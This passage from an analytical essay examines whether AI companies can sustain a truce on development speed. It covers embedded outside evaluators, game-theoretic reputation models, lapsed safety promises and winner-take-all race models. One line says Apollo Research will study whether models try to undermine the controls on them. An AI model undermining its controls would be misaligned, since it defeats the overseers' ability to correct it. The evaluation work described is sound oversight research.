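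Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees'. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step in making promises to pace development verifiable. In the lag model, evaluators who report on unreleased models shorten L, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest using them for that purpose.

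By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced programmes of this kind, on different terms. Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a lower tier of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

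OpenAI signed up four organisations in November:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of how its models behave.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

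Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say that the assessors can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

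These evaluators mostly look for misbehaving models and weak safeguards, but a truce would need them to check how fast the company is advancing. METR's team at Anthropic is probably best placed to do this because it has the broadest access. Rivals would most need information about computing power and training, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists among the things that may be too commercially sensitive to publish. Evaluators could get around this by publishing only a verdict on whether the company had kept within an agreed limit. However, a verdict passed between competitors might serve as evidence of an illegal agreement.

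OpenAI's terms are less suited to verifying a truce. Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company, which are the ones rivals cannot see for themselves. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A company that wanted to race could do so in a training run, or a month, outside the agreed scope. Transluce can, however, publicly report any request for access that OpenAI turns down. A refusal would not prove cheating, but rivals could take it into account.

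Even broad access may not be enough for a small team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. If a team could check a random fifth of a company's projects each month, a secret project would go unchecked for five months on average, with about a one in three chance of lasting longer than that.

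The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace. Goodfire looks less independent. Mowshowitz says its work resembles a contract for OpenAI and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

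Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators post inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Unlike a bank, which cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, an AI company can let a pilot program expire, and it would have the strongest reason to do so just before it started to race. Rivals could treat the evaluators' departure as a warning, provided the company had promised to keep them. Amodei now wants legislation to cover embedded evaluators, which would make them harder to remove but would again rely on a government for enforcement.

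## What does reputation add?

A company's reputation is what others expect it to do, based on what it has done before. AI companies have one reputation with their rivals and another with outsiders. Rivals want to know whether a company will hold back if they do and retaliate if they don't. Outsiders, such as recruits, customers, investors and governments, want to know whether to work for it, buy from it, fund it or regulate it. A record that impresses outsiders may not deter rivals. A company that always held back, even when its rivals didn't, might attract careful researchers, but its rivals could race without fearing a response.

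### Reputation with rivals

In theory, a known last round removes the reason to cooperate in any round. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that cooperation can survive a known last round if one player thinks there is even a small chance that the other is committed to tit for tat.

Suppose companies A and B deal with each other exactly twice, with the standard payoffs and no discounting. A thinks there is a probability q that B is a reciprocator, which always plays tit for tat. Otherwise B is selfish. A will race in the second round, since nobody can punish it afterwards. A selfish B knows this and races in both rounds. So A only has to decide what to do in the first round.

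| A's total payoff | B is a reciprocator | B is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back, then races | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| A races twice | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Holding back first is worth 8q + (1 − q), or 1 + 7q. Racing first is worth 6q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 4q. Holding back is at least as good when

1 + 7q ≥ 2 + 4q, or q ≥ 1/3.

A isn't being generous here. It holds back first so that a reciprocating B will hold back second, when A plans to race.

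With three rounds, a selfish B has a reason to hide that it is selfish. Suppose A will hold back in the first two rounds unless B races. If B races at once, it earns 5, 1 and 1, for a total of 7. If it holds back once and then races, it earns 3, 5 and 1, for a total of 9. So B imitates a reciprocator for one round. But this makes A more tempted to race in the first round, because even a selfish B will be holding back. A will therefore hold back in both of the first two rounds only if q is at least two-thirds.

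Cooperation requires much less trust in long games. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone races has an upper limit that depends on q but not on the length of the game. In the equilibria that are best for both players, all the racing comes at the end. With the standard payoffs, their formula guarantees cooperation in these equilibria until roughly the last 60 rounds if q is 10%, and until roughly the last 600 if q is 1%. They say the formula is loose, so cooperation may last much longer than it guarantees. But AI companies make only a few decisions a year about their biggest training runs, so a guarantee that excludes the last 60 rounds is of little use to them. The two-round and three-round cases are probably a better guide, and they require a lot of trust.

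In this model, a selfish company that races while its partner cooperates reveals that it is selfish, and cooperation ends permanently. But cooperation can continue even if company A knows that company B is selfish, as long as B isn't sure that A knows. B keeps pretending to be cooperative, A may play along, and both benefit. Rival companies' statements about safety can therefore help sustain cooperation even if the rivals don't believe them.

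The result depends on what kind of company B might be. Kreps and colleagues also considered a B that, rather than being committed to tit for tat, might prefer joint restraint to racing against a partner who holds back. If only A thinks the other company might be this type, both race throughout. If each thinks the other might be, they may cooperate until near the end or race from the start. A chief executive who sincerely wants a joint slowdown is closer to this second type, so a reputation for sincerity may not be enough without some sign that the company will also retaliate if its rival races.

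In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller (1993) tested the reputation model in the laboratory. They varied whether subjects could build a reputation and how likely subjects thought it was that their opponent was altruistic. They concluded that the responses strongly supported the model.

### Reputation with outsiders

Rivals that punish a cheating developer by racing also hurt everyone else, but outsiders can punish only the cheater. A researcher who turns down a reckless company, or a customer who leaves it, would usually prefer to do so anyway, so the threat of punishment is credible.

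If a company that breaks a truce suffers a one-time loss of staff and customers worth L points, the discount factor that a grim-trigger truce requires falls from 0.50 to (2 − L)/(4 − L), which is 0.33 when L is 1. The reaction of staff and customers can therefore help sustain a truce even if it is too weak to deter cheating by itself. When L is above 2, a company does better by holding back even in a single round, provided its rival holds back.

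But the effect depends on which companies outsiders punish. If they punish only a company that breaks a truce, two companies that are already racing lose nothing and have no reason to stop. If they punish any company that races, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does, as long as L is above 2.

Outsiders also disagree about what they want from developers. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to give the American government unrestricted military use of its models. The government labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its AI assistant, Claude, while OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War. According to Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, some users then boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude, so the refusal that lost Anthropic the government's business also won it customers.

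Investors often reward speed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI sent some of its investors a note claiming that its rapid expansion of computing capacity gave it a key advantage over Anthropic. An investor with stakes in several AI companies should mind less if one of them slows down and another gains its customers. Many investors hedge this way, although The Information reported that OpenAI had asked investors in a $6.6 billion funding round to stop backing Anthropic, xAI and other rivals. The request wasn't binding, and one large investor said it would not stop them.

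### The race to the top

Amodei's "race to the top" is a theory of how a careful company can improve its rivals. He means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The main example in his November 2026 essay is recruitment. New staff tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join, and those companies adopt it to stop losing candidates.

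Once rivals have copied a practice, the company that started it loses its advantage in hiring and has a reason to adopt another. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says people underestimate it because it works without anyone coordinating it. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

The mechanism avoids the free-rider problem that Olson described. A company that adopts a practice gets the recruits for itself, whereas everyone would benefit from a safer industry. In Olson's terms, the recruits are a selective incentive. The mechanism doesn't require the companies to trust one another or agree on anything.

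But a practice will spread this way only if the staff it attracts are worth more to the developer than the practice costs. Publishing a risk report costs little, but delaying a flagship model for six months is expensive, and some of the best candidates may prefer to work wherever the strongest model is. The mechanism should therefore work better for transparency and testing than for slowing down.

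Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence on its rivals' practices, but that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz, responding to the essay, argues that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices. He considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, so he doesn't think the better practices justify the faster race, especially since Amodei accepts that a company can have some influence without being first. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice to show they fit Anthropic's culture, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. The practice might still spread until the rivals checked whether recruits cared about it.

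An independent researcher could gather better evidence by asking candidates anonymously, after they had chosen an employer, which practices influenced them. If Amodei is right, the companies that lose the most candidates over a practice should adopt it first, before any law requires it or any government asks for it. A company that drops a practice should also hire less successfully. Finally, the practices that spread would have to include some expensive ones. The companies hold most of the hiring records needed for such a study, and they would have to let an outsider see them.

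### Promises up to August 2026

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. If a company in second place kept such a promise, the leader would have less reason to hurry. But OpenAI reserved the right to judge which projects were value-aligned and how close they were.

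For years the clause helped OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI cited it in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one way it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. But its December 2024 proposal for a new corporate structure did not mention the charter. The restructuring had to be acceptable to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's new company must publish the charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out its mission.

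Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had criticised the original plan, reports in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that a lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". The group welcomed the concession but pointed out that the promise to stop competing does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

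*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, sets out a new list that does not include stepping aside for a rival. Altman wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain why the promise to step aside was missing. Desmarais pointed out the omission in Euronews. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company had not formally withdrawn the promise, though it had not repeated it either.

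Outsiders have followed other changes in OpenAI's wording. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the word "safely" had disappeared from the mission statement. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the versions year by year and found that the 2024 one had shrunk to a single sentence. Willison is a programmer who writes a blog, so people with no official role can notice such changes.

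Sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, seven in July 2023, eight that September and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting what models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and searched for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024.

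The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Meta 67% and Apple 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Only Google and Inflection earned points for giving their trust and safety teams real resources or authority.

These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. The companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and they have good reasons to keep security measures private. Some points were also too easy to earn. Many companies received full points for marking AI-generated images and audio because they had no models that produce them. The two scorers for each test agreed only 76% of the time before discussion, partly because the commitments were vague.

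The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other signatories. This gap is consistent with members holding one another to a standard, but they are also leading AI developers, and the commitments suited such companies better. Wang and colleagues also found that the White House had set up no way to monitor compliance, so journalists and academics had to check it themselves. The news site Transformer, for example, had already published *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*.

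At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further by promising to publish policies on how they would assess severe risks and which thresholds they would not cross. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is closer to a promise of restraint, but each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had such policies, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs by the February 2025 deadline. xAI published only a draft, then missed its own deadline for a final version. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed this out in May, and xAI published a full policy in August. Public criticism may have sped this up, though xAI had already said it would publish one.

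Anthropic's policy had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, the company dropped that pledge for cases where it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

The case for the change is reasonable, since a company without a lead cannot delay the frontier of AI capability by pausing alone. But a promise that a company withdraws when rivals are close does not restrain it in a close race. The new condition also depends on Anthropic's lead, whereas a promise meant to persuade rivals to hold back would depend on what they did.

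Amending its safety policy did not obviously hurt Anthropic, which was valued at $800 billion in April, on a par with OpenAI. That doesn't prove that nobody minded, because the company's dispute with the government began in the same month and was winning it customers. The public may react more to a refusal it can easily understand than to an amended safety policy.

### Are broken promises costly enough?

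Vague promises weaken reputation with both audiences. If nobody can tell whether a company has kept its word, its past conduct is a poor guide to what it will do next. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies commit to specific goals, state what evidence would show they had met them, and report on their progress, for example after six months. This would help outsiders judge safety practices. A promise to slow down would also need a measure of speed, which is harder to agree on.

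Changes of leadership are another problem, because rivals are trying to predict people who may not be there later. Amodei himself worked at OpenAI when it adopted the charter, and left in 2020 to found Anthropic. In the two-round example, suppose there is a probability m that a reciprocating B gets new leaders before the second round, and that they race. A should then hold back first only if

q ≥ 1 / (3 − 4m).

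If m is 25%, the trust A needs rises from one-third to one-half. If m is 50%, A only breaks even by holding back, even if it is certain that B's present leaders are reciprocators. Writing a promise into a company's legal documents would lower m, which is why the certificate of incorporation matters.

Journalists, academics and campaigners spotted most of the lapses described above, sometimes within days, but it is hard to find a company that lost much as a result. Breaking a promise does bring bad publicity, which a company can usually avoid by never making the promise. If the penalty for breaking promises rose without any penalty for refusing to make them, companies might promise less.

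Defenders of reputation can argue that it is useful even if it doesn't impress rivals, because it also affects recruitment and regulation. The evidence on regulation is fairly good. OpenAI's charter gave two attorneys general a text they could insist on, and a San Francisco court handles disputes over the resulting agreement with California. But California required OpenAI to publish the charter, not to stop competing, and a promise that a court enforces no longer depends on reputation alone.

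Recruitment is the better test of whether companies can restrain one another without a government, because researchers can act as soon as a company disappoints them. The evidence about recruitment is mostly Amodei's own account, and in the same essay he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line that Mowshowitz quotes with approval.

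## Could one company win for good?

A threat to punish cheating works only if the cheat still has something to lose when the punishment comes. A company that cheats might use its head start to gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that its rivals can no longer punish or catch it. It would then have no reason to care if they went back to racing. This is the most serious objection to the idea that AI companies can restrain one another, because better monitoring and the prospect of dealing with each other for longer do not fully answer it.

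### If everyone knows the last round

If companies know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, and therefore none in any round before it. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. If companies A and B played the standard game exactly ten times, restraint by both throughout would earn each of them 30 points, ignoring discounting, but by backward induction each would earn 10.

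A decisive breakthrough on a known date would be a last round of this kind. The reasoning requires each company to know the date, to know that the other knows it, and to expect the other to reason the same way. Kreps and colleagues showed that a little doubt about what kind of player a rival is can keep cooperation going until near the end, and laboratory subjects who know the number of rounds often cooperate until then too. This is less reassuring for AI than for most repeated games, because cooperation would stop just before the breakthrough, when the danger would probably be greatest.

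Nobody knows when the interaction would end. An uncertain ending lowers the discount factor, δ, but a truce can still hold if the chance of another round always stays high enough.

Cooperation can unravel even if nobody knows when one company will win. If all the companies are certain that one of them will have won by the end of 2030, they have no future cooperation to protect in the last round of 2030, so they have no reason to cooperate then. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the present. The same can happen if the chance of continuing shrinks every year. Once everyone expects it to fall too low to support any cooperation, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before that point either.

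A breakthrough also differs from other ways the game might end. A government takeover could end the game for a company whether or not it cheated. But a company that races improves its own chance of making the breakthrough, so cheating may be worth much more than the usual 5 points.

### How large a prize can a truce survive?

Suppose that a company that cheats gains T now. With probability p, it then wins a permanent prize worth W today. Otherwise, its rival responds and both race for ever. Holding back is at least as good when

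R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + pW + (1 − p) × δP / (1 − δ).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 and a δ of 0.9, lasting cooperation is worth 30 and mutual racing from the next round on is worth 9. The condition simplifies to

W ≤ 9 + 16/p.

| Chance that cheating wins the prize (p) | Largest prize a truce can survive (W) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1,609 |
| 10% | 169 |
| 30% | 62 |
| 100% | 25 |

The size of these prizes can be judged against the value of the companies' future business under a lasting truce. With two companies, that business is worth 30 each, or 60 together. A winner that took over all of it would gain 60, so a truce would just hold if the chance of winning were 30%. With five companies, the whole industry would be worth 150, and the truce would hold at a 10% chance but not at 30%.

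People who expect AI far more capable than humans usually think the prize would be much larger than today's industry. If W were 10,000, a truce would fail once the chance of winning rose above about 0.16%. Managers who agree about almost everything else could therefore disagree about whether a truce is possible because they expect different prizes.

Patience helps little, because a patient company also values a permanent prize more. If p is 10% and the prize pays a fixed amount every round, a truce can survive a prize of up to about 19 points a round when δ is 0.9. Even as δ approaches 1, that limit rises only to 21. In the ordinary repeated game, by contrast, enough patience makes any gain from a single round of cheating too small to matter.

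A decisive prize also makes it riskier to trust a rival. Suppose that if both companies race from the start, neither gains a decisive advantage, but a company that holds back alone may lose everything. Without a prize, A needs to be only about 6% sure that B is playing grim trigger for holding back to be worthwhile. With a prize of 100 and a 10% chance of winning it, A needs to be 22% sure. If the prize is 150, A needs to be 50% sure, even though the truce is still an equilibrium.

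Faster detection helps here too, because it leaves a company that cheats less time to win. If a company racing alone had a 2% chance each month of gaining a decisive advantage, it would have an 11% chance over six undetected months and 22% over a year. With the rest of the example unchanged, the largest prize the truce could survive would be 809 with one month of secrecy, 149 with six months and 83 with a year.

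### Races with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known early model of such a race, in which n teams compete only once to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for weaker technology by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

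A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. When e is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than letting another team win. But the cut also adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when

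s = μ / (en),

or at full safety if that expression is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. Safety improves if capability matters more (a higher μ), because cutting corners then makes less difference to who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

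| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Surprisingly, more information makes things worse. If capabilities are public, the leader picks a level of safety just low enough that the second team would not want to beat it. If the gap between their capabilities is Δ, the second team would have to cut its safety to s − Δ to overtake a leader with safety s, so winning would be worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that safety level. If e is 1 and Δ is 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and its AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

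This result differs from the earlier finding that visibility helps companies keep a truce because teams in this model choose their safety level only once. They can use what they learn to judge how close the race is, but not to reward or punish anyone. If a decisive breakthrough were near enough to make the AI race resemble a single round, showing rivals how close they were could do more harm than good.

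The model also makes the strong assumptions that the first AI settles everything, that all teams are equally hostile to one another, and that no team can respond to another's choice. The results show what follows if one breakthrough decides the race, but they are not evidence that one breakthrough would decide it.

### When reciprocity stops working

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, treat the race as a repeated game. Two developers need a certain number of rounds to reach "AI supremacy" in some field. They earn a small benefit each round, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A developer that ignores safety avoids the costs of safety and, in the main example, moves 1.5 times as fast, but it risks a disaster that wipes out its earnings.

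Each simulated developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or tit for tat. Developers tend to copy strategies that earn more, so the simulations show which ones spread. The outcome depends on how many rounds it takes to win the prize. If it takes only a few, the prize is worth far more than the profits along the way, but those profits matter more in a very long race.

When the prize is near, tit for tat fails because it develops safely in the first round while an unsafe rival pulls ahead. It then copies the rival's speed but never makes up the lost ground, so the rival takes the whole prize. In a long race, tit for tat also matches the rival after the first round, but the rival gains almost nothing from its one-round lead.

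In the near case, with these numbers, all developers would be better off playing safe if the risk of disaster were above 33%. But in the simulations, safe conduct beats unsafe conduct only if the risk is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers race although they would all prefer not to. The 78% threshold is the same for tit for tat as for always playing safe, so reciprocity adds nothing. With five teams, the threshold rises to about 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one developer that ignores safety and wins.

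In the distant case, reciprocity makes a large difference. If nobody can catch unsafe developers and fine them or take their products off the market, tit for tat spreads at the expense of unsafe play once the risk is above 25%, while always playing safe does so only above 64%. Han and colleagues therefore warn that advertising an imminent breakthrough could speed up the race and weaken precautions. The companies' forecasts may thus matter even if they turn out to be wrong.

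*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), a revised version of the paper, adds a warning against regulating every race. If the risk is low, developers can do better by moving fast, and rules that slow them down leave them worse off. But this conclusion is based only on the developers' average payoffs. A society that also counted the harm to everyone else would want more safety than the model implies.

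The two models differ from the repeated games in earlier sections because nobody can take back the prize once a firm has won it. Later work has added regulation, differences between teams, and uncertainty about rivals. Fudenberg and Koh's models let firms adjust their speed to one another's conduct, but profits grow smoothly and no firm ever wins outright, so these models are more favourable to cooperation than a race that one firm could win would be.

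### What people do in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested a short version of the race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person played a technology company against one other person. In every round, both chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round, so nobody knew in advance which round would be the last.

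The player with the most steps won 100 points, and ties split the prize. Only winners risked losing everything they had earned. That risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Mutual unsafe play was worth 68 points before accounting for the risk of ruin, and about 61, 27 or 7 points after, depending on the group. Mutual safe play was worth 59 points in all three groups, which at the highest risk was more than eight times the value of mutual unsafe play.

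People still played unsafe in more than half of their choices. After the first round, they did so on average 64% of the time at the lowest maximum risk and 56% at each of the other two. The experimenters had predicted that people would play safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. They had also expected people's general taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

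Holding back was so hard partly because the winner takes nearly everything, which makes even a small lead valuable. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the average length, and B always plays safe. If A plays unsafe once and safe otherwise, it finishes half a step ahead and wins the full 100-point prize. At the highest maximum risk, that one unsafe round carries only a 10% chance of ruin, so A expects about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout.

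The other player's previous move was the most reliable predictor of unsafe play. The odds of someone playing unsafe were more than twice as high after their opponent had done so. This resembles tit for tat, but in this experiment it often spread unsafe play instead of restraining it. People who started by playing unsafe also tended to continue, though the evidence for this was weaker.

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Domingos and Han found that people who were behind played unsafe more often, at least when both players had just played safe. But this was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis, and they looked for it after their original predictions had failed. The variables they studied also explain little of the variation in individual choices. Participants played online for a few pounds, and the risk fell only on the winner, so their choices are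 at best a rough guide to how companies would act when their recklessness could harm everyone.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each produced 60 sets of choices. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for the human players. The people varied much more among themselves than most of the models did from one game to the next.

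These results are weak evidence of how a real race would go. When Pham and colleagues tested another, smaller model, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Telling models to take more or fewer risks changed their rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, which suggests that the instructions mattered more than any settled preference.

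Pham and colleagues reanalyzed the human data with a different statistical method, and the opponent's previous move was again by far the best predictor of unsafe play. Adding competitors had no clear effect on the models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 16% of its choices with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. These were small exploratory tests, and changing the number of players also changed the payoffs, so they do not show whether larger races are more dangerous.

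### How long do leads last?

All of this assumes that a company could win for good. The main argument for this is that AI is starting to speed up AI research. A company with the best model could use it to build a better one sooner, use that one to go faster still, and pull away before its rivals could respond.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and both companies take the same path. The leader builds a model that makes research ten times as fast. By the time the follower builds an equivalent model six months later, the leader has made 60 months of progress at the old speed. Both then move at the faster speed. The gap in capability is now ten times as large, but the follower is still six months behind on the calendar.

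Faster research therefore does not make a lead permanent by itself. The leader has to use its six months to stop the follower from reaching the same level, for example by taking its customers, buying up scarce computing power or disabling its systems. Or the leader's early success could bring in so much money and computing power that it moves faster than the follower ever could. But the lag could shrink if the follower copies the leader's methods, hires its staff or learns from its released models.

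Recent evidence on released models suggests that leads are short. First place on the Artificial Analysis index changed hands at least twice between October and mid-November 2026, and Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He has a stake in the question because he argues for a slower pace, but a chief executive trying to impress investors would have more reason to exaggerate his company's lead.

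This evidence has two weaknesses. The rankings cover only released models, and a company trying to win outright might keep its best model for its own research. Leads have also been short while people still directed most of the research, so past leads might be a poor guide to future ones if AI systems took over most of that work.

The evidence for a large speed-up is also incomplete. Much of it comes from the companies themselves, and writing code faster does not necessarily speed up research by the same amount, because researchers still have to run experiments, which take time and computing power. If coding took up half of the work and the rest did not speed up, writing code ten times faster would less than double the overall pace.

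*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about competition between states, argues that it is "not obvious" that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. It also responds to people who want to race so that an adversary cannot win, arguing that their fear of the adversary's advantage is equally a reason for an agreement under which neither side gets one. In the formula, A gives up its own chance of winning under a truce but is also protected from B's. A gets this protection only if B keeps to the truce, so the argument makes a truce more attractive but no easier to enforce.

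On current evidence, a permanent win within the next few months looks unlikely, but nobody can reliably estimate the chance. That uncertainty matters because, under the formula, a truce holds with a chance of up to about 11% if the prize is 150, but only below about 1.6% if the prize is 1,000. Leads have usually been short, which can make a 30% chance seem implausible, but it is hard to tell 1% from 3% on that basis.

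### If winning could ruin everyone

A company that wins by racing may cause a disaster that leaves it with nothing. If the probability of this is d, a prize of W is worth only (1 − d)W. With a prize of 300 and a 10% chance of winning, a truce fails if d is zero, because the prize exceeds the limit of 169, but it holds if d is at least 44%. With a 30% chance of winning, d would have to be at least 79%.

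These figures fall if managers regard a disaster as worse than ending up with nothing. If they count it as a loss of 300, a d of about 22% is enough in the 10% case. As in the shared-danger models, a greater hazard makes racing less attractive, which gives worried companies a reason to keep a truce even when they think they might win.

The danger has much less effect on companies that are already racing. Suppose two companies each have a 50% chance of winning a prize of 300, and there is a 40% chance of disaster whichever wins. Both count a disaster as a loss of 300.

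- A company that keeps racing expects 0.6 × 0.5 × 300 − 0.4 × 300 = −30.
- A company that drops out expects −0.4 × 300 = −120, because its rival wins and the danger remains.

Both keep racing, although each would be better off if neither did. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls conditions like these, in which players race even though they expect to lose by it, the "suicide region". A company loses the same 120 in a disaster whether it races or drops out, so the danger does not affect its choice. The danger would affect its choice if dropping out made the remaining company slow down and take more care, as the leader does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues when its rivals are further behind.

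*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes sharing the prize, for example through a windfall clause, which commits a company to give away part of any extraordinary profits. If the two companies in the example agreed to split the prize equally, each would expect a payoff of −30 whether it raced or dropped out, so a small additional cost of racing or a little concern for others would be enough to make them stop. In the earlier case, with a prize of 300 and a 10% chance of winning, a company that had to give away 44% of the prize would no longer gain by breaking a truce.

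A company that promised to share its gains with its rivals would have to pay them after it had won. By then they could no longer punish it, so repeated interaction would give it no reason to keep the promise. The companies could sign a contract in advance, but a court would have to enforce it against what might be the most powerful company in the world. Each could instead own shares in the others from the start, which would be harder to undo but might give competition authorities a reason to object.

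The same paper also analyzes two other remedies. Making companies legally liable for the harm they cause can discourage unsafe deployment, but this again depends on a government. Verifying one another's research slows the race while a breakthrough is distant. Near the end, however, verification can make the situation less stable, because a company close to a breakthrough may rush for it. Sharing the prize would reduce that temptation if the companies had made a binding agreement to share it before anyone got close.

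## Can newcomers undo the restraint?

The tests so far have assumed a fixed set of companies, but a company outside a truce can also undo it by catching up while the others hold back. Restraint makes this easier because a newcomer has less ground to make up when the leaders slow down. If the leaders also buy fewer chips and hire fewer researchers, a newcomer can get both more cheaply.

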